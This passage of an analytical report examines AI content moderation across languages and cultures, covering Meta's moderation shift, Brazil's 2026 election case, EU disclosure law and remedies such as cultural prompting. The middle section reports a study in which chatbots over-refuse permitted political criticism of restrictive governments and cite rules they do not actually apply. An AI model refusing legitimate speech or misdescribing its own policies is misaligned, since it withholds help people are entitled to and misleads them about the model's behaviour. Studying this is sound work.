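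In November, Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the change had gone badly. Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their accounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that the rules allow. Some teams had lost half their staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams found they no longer existed. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected, even if they knew somebody at Meta.

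Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It also said that the same rules apply to everyone and that users can appeal.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Employees are more likely to hear about the cases that went wrong, and those whose colleagues have lost their jobs may take a harsher view. Meta has a strong financial interest in the change and chose which results to release. But the employees' main complaint concerns languages other than English, and an average across all languages can't show whether it is justified.

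Outside groups have also noticed more restrictions. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. Some of the increase may come from more people knowing about the group and reporting their cases to it. The 2026 count also starts in January, before Meta announced the new systems, and it doesn't separate mistaken takedowns from justified ones.

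### What an average error rate can hide

Moderation can improve on average while getting worse in one language. Suppose a platform reviews a million posts a week in three languages, first with people and then with language models.

| Language | Posts reviewed | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800,000 | 40,000 (5.0%) | 32,000 (4.0%) |
| Spanish | 150,000 | 9,000 (6.0%) | 7,200 (4.8%) |
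| Tamil | 50,000 | 4,000 (8.0%) | 7,000 (14.0%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 53,000 (5.3%) | 46,200 (4.6%) |

Total mistakes fall by 13%, the same improvement that Meta reports, but mistakes in Tamil rise by 75%. Tamil makes up only 5% of the posts, so the drop in English mistakes more than offsets the rise in Tamil ones.

The same total could come from a big improvement in Tamil. If the models made 2,000 mistakes in Tamil and 37,000 in English, there would still be 46,200 altogether. That would fit the Oversight Board's hopes for low-resource languages, but we can't tell from the published average which case occurred.

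The definition of a mistake also matters. Meta says it compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That standard is sensible when the reviewers know the language and the place well. If they don't know the dialect, a model that correctly interprets a local joke could be marked wrong for disagreeing with them. Even reviewers who know the dialect may disagree with one another, as the annotators in CREHate did.

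Meta also reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. If the total was 300 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed up to 300 million pieces.

This rate is low partly because it counts everything people post, and most posts are harmless and never at risk of removal. It doesn't measure how often removals are mistaken, which was probably the problem described in the leaked Arabic document. If Meta removed a billion pieces of content and 200 million of those removals were wrong, one removal in five would be a mistake, but the published rate, which is a share of the 300 billion, would be only 0.07%.

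Small languages have almost no effect on a global error rate. If a language accounted for 0.05% of all content, a platform could wrongly remove every post in it and still report a rate below 0.1%, as long as it made few mistakes elsewhere.

Quarterly totals can also hide short failures. Meta reports that wrongful removals more than doubled for "a very brief period" in late 2025 because of a bug, while its rate of mistakes otherwise remained consistent. If wrongful removals doubled for three days, the total for a 92-day quarter would rise by only about 3%. The extra removals would matter much more if those three days came just before an election.

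Meta is also starting to use AI to estimate prevalence, which is how common rule-breaking content is on its platforms. This could make the estimates better and cheaper. But if similar models remove hateful posts and estimate how many are left, they could miss the same local insults both times, and the estimate would then leave out hateful posts that should have been removed. Prevalence estimates already depend on who labels the samples. The estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

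### The Brazilian election

Brazil's October 2026 presidential election led to a court case about many of these problems. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in a runoff on 25 October. On 10 October, Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured Bolsonaro.

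Some of the campaign's examples involved automatic translation. Users wrote comments such as "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which means "Flávio, future prisoner!!". According to the filings, which Wallace describes, Meta's tool translated this as "Flávio future president!!".

If the campaign's account is accurate, this was more a language error than a cultural one. *Presidiário*, an ordinary Portuguese word for a convict, looks like the word for president. "Future president" is also a common phrase in an election, so a model that relied on likely wording could easily make this mistake. Someone who knew that a court had convicted Jair Bolsonaro in 2025 of plotting a coup might have noticed the mistake sooner. It would affect moderation only if a system judged the translation instead of the original, as in the meme experiments by Wang and colleagues. The filings, as Wallace describes them,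 don't establish that Meta did this.

The campaign also alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported on internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

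On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. Four days later, it found Meta's answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove it had restricted neither candidate. Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours whenever an automated system restricted one of the campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors for the electoral court replied that the errors differed between the candidates, and they thought this difference made a purely technical explanation less likely.

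Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. On 10 November, the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million (Hughes, 2026, *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*). The fine covers three days at 500,000 reais a day and six at 1 million. The judges found that Meta had responded late and followed some orders incompletely or not at all. They found no evidence so far that it had tried to influence the result. Proving intent would require strong evidence in a separate case.

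Meta's own figures on its chatbot, Meta AI, showed the clearest difference between the candidates, as Macia (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*. The chatbot refused 98.1% of requests for images relating to Lula, but only 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro. The judge in charge of the case accepted that Meta had taken steps to reduce this gap, but did not accept that it had proved equal treatment.

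A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. A filter might have been stricter about images of a sitting president, or users might have asked for different kinds of images of the two men. The gap could also reflect a political preference. Because the chatbot was refusing requests rather than judging posts, the figures don't measure how accurately Meta moderates posts in Portuguese.

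| Claim | Basis | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's tool translated "prisoner" as "president" | Examples in the Lula campaign's filings | Allegation of a language error, with no reported court finding |
| Lula's accounts faced more restrictions | The campaign's complaint and a press report on internal messages | Meta blames technical errors |
| Meta AI refused far more image requests for Lula | Meta's own figures | A documented difference with no established cause |
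| Meta complied late and incompletely | The court's ruling | Established |
| Meta meant to help Bolsonaro | The campaign's complaint | Not proven |

So no one has yet proven a cultural error in this case. BSR's 2022 review is much better evidence of such an error, because it compared two languages in the same conflict and identified specific causes, such as the missing Hebrew classifier.

A failure in the United States is another reason not to blame every mistake in Brazil on language. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta executive first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Both explanations concern account activity, which a system can misjudge in any language.

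On the day of the ruling, Brazil's Federal Police opened an investigation into suspected foreign interference, which will include possible manipulation of platforms' algorithms, as Lourenço (2026) reports in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*. Public evidence may remain limited because the electoral court kept Meta's technical documents on its algorithms secret. The court itself had trouble finding out what Meta's systems had done, even though it could fine the company up to a million reais a day. Macia notes that the judge criticised Meta for submitting reports in English and making generic statements that were hard to verify.

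### Other large platforms

When the pandemic sent its reviewers home in 2020, YouTube let automated systems remove more videos without human review. It removed about 11 million videos from April to June, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter, and reinstated about 160,000 on appeal, roughly four times as many. YouTube had deliberately accepted more over-removal to avoid leaving harmful videos up, and it later brought back more human review. Its classifiers were much simpler than current language models, so the size of the increase doesn't predict what will happen at Meta, but Meta faces the same choice between removing too much and leaving harmful content up.

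TikTok has moved in the same direction as Meta. In August 2025, it announced plans that put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk while it expanded its use of AI. It said automated systems already removed about 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. The figure doesn't measure how often those systems are right in each language.

X, formerly Twitter, made deep cuts to its safety teams after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. APC cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that use of derogatory terms for gay men rose by 58% and for transgender people by 62%. X also reinstated suspended accounts and changed its attitude to moderation, so the staff cuts can't explain the whole rise. The example is a warning about removing reviewers, but it doesn't show what happens when language models replace them.

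### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose some of the information that an average leaves out. Under Article 15, online platforms must report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Small companies are generally exempt. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, and give the number and qualifications of their human moderators for each language. Article 42 applies to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

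The staffing figures have already revealed cuts that outsiders might otherwise have missed. In May 2024, the European Commission asked X to explain why its latest report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than the one before. The team covered 7 of the EU's 24 official languages, down from 11. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect their data for a common template, which should make their reports easier to compare.

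The accuracy figures are harder to use because companies can measure accuracy in different ways. One convenient measure is the share of automated removals that the company reverses on appeal, which depends partly on how many users appeal. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 removals in each are mistakes. If half of the wronged users appeal in one language and a tenth in the other, and every justified appeal succeeds, the platform will report error rates of 5% and 1%, although the true rate is 10% in both. Users of the second language may appeal less often because they don't know how, or because the appeal form isn't available in their language.

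The breakdown covers only official EU languages, which leaves out many of the languages in which moderation has failed. Arabic and Turkish are excluded despite having millions of speakers in Europe, as are Burmese, Amharic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Portuguese is included, but a platform's figure would describe its service in the EU, and a model that handles posts from Lisbon well might still misread political slang from Recife.

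Researchers may be able to fill some of these gaps. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study serious risks in the EU, and detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A researcher could use it to study how often a platform wrongly removes Arabic posts in France. The Act gives researchers no such right for Arabic posts in Morocco unless they connect their request to a risk within the EU.

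## Should a system follow local norms that restrict speech or minorities?

A model that fits a culture closely may reproduce its prejudices and censorship. One of the ten questions behind the cultural map that Tao and colleagues used is about homosexuality. In a country where most respondents condemn it, a model gets a better alignment score by condemning it too, even though the person asking for advice may be gay.

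A "culture" measured this way is an average, so it mostly reflects the majority. It can also reflect the government, which influences what people dare to publish. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that American models absorb state influence from text in other languages. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it replied that China isn't generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

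### Requests to criticise a leader

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten commercial models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each place had four targets of criticism: a named leader, a high office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

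In March 2026, the Board sent each model seven English prompts about every target, five times each, from an Australian internet address. Two prompts requested political criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Of the last two, one asked the model to justify violence against the target, and the other asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing it. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable reply. An automatic classifier then identified refusals, which included flyers that praised their target or stayed neutral. It agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

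On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, highlights the figure for China, which was 45%. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
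| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These eight models refused only about 6% and 26% of the time on average, so the other two, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused much more often, with combined averages of roughly 44% and 66%.

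The Board also estimated the effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, places and targets. The odds of a refusal (refusals divided by compliant replies) were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 27. The interval is probably so wide because the study compares only ten places, and repeating the prompts doesn't increase that number.

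Some models cited the law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro replied to one request for a flyer that it couldn't generate content that "critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws" (laws against insulting a monarch). Other refusals cited rules that the models didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and said this applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

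The models refused to give opinions about restrictive and permissive governments equally often, 41% of the time. They refused nearly all requests involving violence (94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones). When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. The models that refused least often had the most influence on these results. For example, both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese.

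### Why the models refuse

The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause. The models may have picked up the pattern from their training data or during post-training, or the developers may have restricted them deliberately. Suzor, a Board member, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects. The Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the study but got no immediate reply, according to Tang.

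National law alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of them, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey enforces laws against criticism, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Erdoğan. Some models may have learned to refuse more requests on certain subjects, such as China's disputes. The law may still matter in some cases, since lèse-majesté or criminal penalties appeared in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning for almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs.

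The Board concludes that models extend restrictive laws to people in free countries, such as someone in Brisbane who wants to protest against events in China. The effect on that person is real, but the prompts don't show that the models knew where the user was. The flyer prompt began with "There is a protest in" and the name of the place, and didn't mention Australia. A model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Bangkok, where handing out the flyer might lead to prison. This could explain why most models refused flyers more often than limericks, although flyers are also more directly political. Adding "I live in Brisbane" to the prompt would be a simple way to test this explanation.

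The study has other limits. Only two prompts asked for political criticism, and all the prompts were in English. The Board used the models through developer interfaces, turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly, so ordinary chatbots may behave differently. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and makes one of the models, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

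Even so, the results show that developers can avoid this pattern. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to write the flyers or limericks, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups of countries. A company may have good reasons not to produce political flyers at all, and a rule applied equally to both groups, as GPT-5.2's appears to be, doesn't favour governments that jail their critics.

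### A warning is different from a refusal

A culturally competent model should know about lèse-majesté laws, which prohibit insulting a monarch. In XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues reward models for noticing such laws. This helps identify models that would fail to warn a tourist about them. But a score based on awareness doesn't distinguish a model that mentions the law and then helps from one that gives the law as its reason for refusing.

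Suppose a student in Chiang Mai asks a model for a flyer criticising the king. The model could tell her that Thai law punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison, and then write the flyer. Knowing the risk, she could still print it, tone it down or give up the idea. The warning would not restrict her speech, but a refusal would, because the model would be making that decision for her.

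She could write the flyer herself, so one chatbot's refusal doesn't silence her. The Oversight Board is more worried about the combined effect. A bank's assistant, a school's writing tool and a search engine may all use the same model, and a restriction in it can affect all of them without their users knowing.

Warnings can also do harm if they are exaggerated or take the place of an answer. The Board asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest. Of the 232 negative replies about protests against restrictive governments, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive governments. But danger doesn't make a protest unjustified. A better answer would give the reasons for protesting and then describe the danger separately.

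Some refusals protect other people's rights and are not censorship, such as when a model won't write a call to attack a minority. The Board itself has found that companies should remove posts that incite violence.

### One standard, local adaptation or several views

Companies could apply one standard everywhere, adapt to each country, or present several views and let the user choose. These approaches can lead to very different answers for someone whose society rejects him. Suppose a 20-year-old man lives in a country that imprisons men for having sex with men. He asks a chatbot how to tell a male friend that he is in love with him.

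The Oversight Board favours a worldwide standard based on human rights. It relies on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when national requirements conflict with them. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, argues that the Declaration is a widely accepted basis because all UN member states have endorsed it and later treaties build on it. The best argument for this position is that rights protect people whom the local majority or government would silence and whom a national average leaves out.

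Under this standard, the chatbot would help the young man work out what to say, warn him about the law, and suggest that he avoid putting anything in writing.

However, the Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation. The UN Human Rights Committee ruled in 1994 that Tasmania's laws against sex between men violated the right to privacy, but many governments don't accept this interpretation. They can object that the standard is Western rather than universal. This objection has some force when a company in California interprets the rights by itself. It is a weaker reason to refuse the young man, because he is the one asking for help, and he may not share his government's view.

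Supporters of local adaptation would let each country decide more for itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* argues that few countries can build the most advanced models, and that governments want systems adapted to their needs, not just translated. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes local curricula and teaching methods. Adaptation can also keep a service available, because if a company ignores national law, the government may block its chatbot, and the young man would then lose access to it altogether.

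The same technique can serve a government's political aims. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports on a planned version for the United Arab Emirates that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. The chairman of G42, the partner company, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. According to one person who worked on the project, the UAE hopes the chatbot will express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. These details were still under discussion at the time.

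Adapting to a curriculum, a law and a political line are different things. Parents and teachers in Estonia can read the curriculum and argue about it. A law may bind a company that operates in the country, but the company doesn't have to make its model express a ruler's preferred opinions. It would be very helpful to the young man if the chatbot's answers took into account the local penalties and how families there tend to react, but adopting the local moral judgment would mean refusing to help him or telling him to suppress his feelings.

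A system can avoid giving a verdict by showing several views, the Overton pluralism described earlier. Anthropic comes close to this on politics. The Oversight Board notes that the company trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and that Claude models often responded to requests for opinions with facts or several perspectives. The main argument for this approach is that it respects the user's judgment and doesn't require the company to settle moral disputes for the whole world.

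The young man asked how to tell his friend. A reply that weighed condemnation against acceptance would instead address whether homosexuality is wrong, and he might take it as a reproach. If he did ask that question, an account of what different religious and secular thinkers believe could help him. Somebody would still have to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. If the model included whatever is popular locally, it might have to present prison as a reasonable response to his feelings. Leaving that view out requires a standard that doesn't depend on local opinion, and human rights are the obvious candidate.

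It therefore seems best to use the three approaches for different purposes. Human rights should determine whether the model helps, and local knowledge should inform the help it gives. Presenting several views is useful when a user asks a moral question that people disagree on. The hardest cases arise when a government threatens to ban the service. A company may then have to choose between withholding some answers and leaving all its users in that country without the chatbot.

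If a company decides to withhold answers, it can at least limit the damage. Social media companies sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it, so people elsewhere can still see it. The Board also wants AI companies to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, and which country's law it comes from. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reports that the global version of ChatGPT will notify users in the UAE when content violates local rules. The young man would then know that a fuller answer exists. The notice should come from the company's own records of its restrictions, since the models in the Board's study often cited policies they didn't follow.

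### Who may speak for a culture?

Some people want parts of their culture kept out of AI. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues at Google, 2026) surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025, asking whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI tools.

| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
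|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon (56 people) | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| UAE | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Indonesia | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| France | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| South Korea | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |

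The figures don't support the researchers' claim of "a significant global consensus" that some things should be off limits. Fewer than half of respondents in each country answered "yes", and "no" was the more common answer in eight of the 13. The figures do show that a large minority objects in every country, which is still important.

Religion was the most consistent concern. People mentioned sacred practices, symbols and texts, and one Nigerian answered "prayers". Others named painful history, such as slavery in the United States. Respondents also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, which gives developers a reason to let a model decline when it would otherwise invent a sacred ritual. The survey also asked whether AI should add a disclaimer, offer several versions or decline when it is unsure how to depict a culture, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

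The respondents don't represent their countries equally well. By the paper's figures, everyone surveyed in Nigeria was under 35, and weighting can't supply the views of older people who didn't take part. The survey was also open to anyone living in a country, whatever their background. The paper's example of a forbidden subject from the UAE is "Pyramids and Egyptian monuments", which suggests the respondent was thinking of Egypt.

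Nationality may not be the identity that matters most to people. When respondents chose the three identities most important to their culture, 48% included religion or tradition and 36% included nationality. Ethnicity or tribe averaged 34% but reached at least 70% in Indonesia and Nigeria. van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes.

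This matters because they recommend settings that would make a model more or less likely to refuse depending on the user's location. In the UAE, such a setting could impose the wishes of 42% on everyone else. It could also hide facts that a minority needs. One Indonesian respondent thought it was better not to show massacres, but the victims' families might want people to know what happened.

The philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which defend a group against decisions by the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit what the group's own members may do or say. A community seeks an external protection when it asks outsiders not to generate fake versions of its sacred ceremonies, and an internal restriction when it asks a chatbot not to discuss doubts about the faith with its members. The case for granting the first request is much stronger, although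 even that request could go too far if it stopped journalists or historians from describing the ceremonies.

The Google researchers also want developers to consult religious scholars and the custodians of religious communities about what counts as sacred. They know things developers don't, but they often have an interest in how much dissent their community allows. Developers would get a fuller picture if they also asked women, converts, gay members and people who have left. A religious scholar can explain which prayers a model shouldn't imitate, but that doesn't give him authority over what a woman losing her faith may ask it.

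## What reduces the failures?

After developers decide which local knowledge a model should use, they have to get the model to use it. The cheapest way is to add a sentence to the prompt. Retraining the model or paying people who know the place costs more. Most of these remedies improve test scores, but there is little evidence yet that they help real users.

### Naming the country in the prompt

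Cultural prompting takes almost no effort. A developer adds a line like "You are a citizen of Jordan" above the question, without changing the model.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used Hofstede's 24 questions to measure how far naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, first without a country and then with each of six countries. For each country, they added up the differences between the model's scores and the country's real scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total, for example, fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1's scores moved further from the real ones for five of the six countries.

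The results also depended on the country:

| Country in the prompt | Change in distance, all eight models |
|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

The models' answers for Japan and China improved but remained far from those countries' scores, even in the two Chinese models. France was the clearest failure. When the prompt named France, all eight models gave answers closer to American scores than to French ones, by 72 points on average. These answers were also closer to American scores than those the models gave when the prompt named no country. Perhaps "French" brings up a general Western profile in these models, but the study didn't test this. Tao and colleagues had similarly found that telling GPT-4o to be Finnish moved its answers away from Finland's.

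*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (March 2026) compares a simple country prompt with one that software has optimised. A second language model proposes different wordings, and the software keeps the one that brings the target model closest to a set of training countries on the cultural map. The researchers then tested that wording on other countries.

| Model | No country | "You are a citizen of ..." | Optimised prompt |
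|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The figures are average distances from the real countries. The simple sentence reduced them by 29% to 56%, and the optimised prompt reduced them further for every model except Llama 3.3. The optimised column shows the better result from two search methods, with a large model proposing the wordings. When a very small model proposed them, the result was often no better than the simple sentence.

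Alignment improved most for countries far from the default. Optimisation moved GPT-OSS 120B 4.29 units closer to Jordan, but only 0.14 closer to the United States. Alignment with some countries was still poor afterwards, and some prompts that improved the average made alignment with particular countries worse.

Better survey answers don't guarantee better work on other tasks. Arif and colleagues found that naming the country helped with etiquette, but Lee and colleagues found that it didn't help with hate speech. Telling a chatbot where an event is taking place therefore seems sensible, but a platform shouldn't expect naming the country to fix its moderation.

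### A panel instead of one persona

A single national persona also ignores disagreement within the country. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with four personas based on World Values Survey data: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus one for the country as a whole. The model judges the same dilemma under each persona, and the paper's method, DISCA, moves the model's usual answer towards the average of the four.

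The researchers argue that the method should be more cautious when the panel disagrees. Under a simplified model of the panel, the best share of the suggested change to make is:

share = (change needed)² / ((change needed)² + variance between personas / number of personas)

If the change needed is 2 and the variance among four personas is 4, the share is 2² / (2² + 4/4) = 80%. If the variance is 16, the share falls to 50%. In practice, nobody knows the change needed, so DISCA uses a rougher rule. It moves most of the way to the average and makes further adjustments only when two separate calculations agree.

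In the main test, models chose whom a car should spare in a crash, and their choices were compared with real preferences from 20 countries. DISCA reduced the gap between the two by 10% to 24% for six of the seven models and by 3% for the smallest. Adding a paragraph about the country's values to the prompt barely helped.

The method needs the model's numerical score for each possible answer, which a chatbot that returns only text doesn't provide. It also depends on the World Values Survey, which covers about 66 countries and territories. A crash dilemma with two options is much simpler than a conversation about an arranged marriage.

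### Cultural content in training data

A prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs (2026) looked for cultural content in the public datasets that developers use at different stages of training. They had a language model tag 5.6 million samples. A question about the Baisakh Purnima festival, for example, counted as cultural.

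| Stage of training | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci | 12.1% |
| Preference optimisation | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training for reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

The share of cultural content falls sharply after pre-training, though it is higher in the preference data than in the fine-tuning data. One reason for the fall is that post-training focuses on technical skills. Maths makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci samples and 89% of those from OpenThoughts. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88% in pre-training to 49% in fine-tuning, and in medicine from 30% to 6%.

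The method probably exaggerates the fall. The tagger processed whole documents from the pre-training data but only the users' prompts from the other datasets, and a long document is more likely to mention a custom. The pre-training sample also included the same number of documents for nearly every language, so 65% isn't the share in the full dataset. The tagger's agreement with people about cultural content ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These problems probably don't explain the whole drop from 65% to 12%, but they may explain the difference between 12% and 18%.

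Sahu and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't solve the problem, because it relies on the model already having the knowledge. The figures can also be read more hopefully. If pre-training covers a custom and post-training rarely does, the model may know the custom but have had little practice using it, and a prompt could then help. This would fit the gap that Arif and colleagues found between recognising a custom and recommending it.

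Prompting is likely to work worst for cultures that the pre-training data covers least. In the Spanish texts, 32% of the cultural samples with an identifiable place were about Spain, compared with 4% about Chile. In Portuguese, 74% were about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. The low scores of models built for one country suggest that more text in a language doesn't automatically help.

The researchers tried two ways of using their tags, both with a small model of 3.35 billion parameters. First, they trained a finished model further on only the cultural samples. Its accuracy on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 percentage points, but its accuracy in maths fell by 5 points.

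The second approach worked better. It was to train a model on all the data, with labels added for features such as the place and the kind of cultural content. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised accuracy by 8 points on social norms and 6 points on a test of stereotyping, with no loss in maths, but lowered it by 1 point on everyday cultural knowledge. Labels may help a model use what it learns, but they don't add facts that the data lacks.

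### Tuning for the task

Another remedy is to tune a model on survey answers in the hope that it will handle other cultural tasks better. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tuning improves moderation and proposes an alternative called CultureManager.

A developer gives CultureManager a task (such as detecting hate speech), some unlabelled examples and a list of cultures. GPT-4o writes search queries about each culture, and a search tool finds web pages and summarises them. GPT-4o then turns the summaries into labelled training examples in the task's format, about 1,000 for each culture. The system trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each culture and leaves the main model unchanged. When a post comes in, a router (the main model with a special prompt) predicts which culture it belongs to and switches on that culture's adapter.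 If no culture fits, the main model handles the post without an adapter.

The researchers measured the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that flags 80 of 100 hateful posts but also flags 80 harmless ones has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.62, or 62 on the scale used below. Each figure below is an average over two tasks, using a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

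| Language | Untuned | Cultural prompt | Tuned on survey values | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 61.7 |

Tuning models on answers to values surveys improved results in Arabic and Turkish, changed little in Bengali and Spanish, and made results worse in Chinese. In all five languages, it scored lower than a prompt that required no training. This isn't very surprising, since survey answers about the importance of family don't teach a model which words people use as insults.

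CultureManager had the highest average in this table for every language, but its scores could vary widely between training runs, and it did not lead on every task. On Chinese gender bias, it averaged 35.6 over five runs with a standard deviation of 14.9, so a single run could easily score close to the untuned model's 16.7. On Arabic offensive language, it scored 69.4, below the prompt's 76.2.

The other Chinese task was spam detection, which depends less on culture. CultureManager raised F1 on this task from 43.3 to 63.5, but 482 of the 1,000 test messages were spam, so a program that flagged every message would have scored 65.

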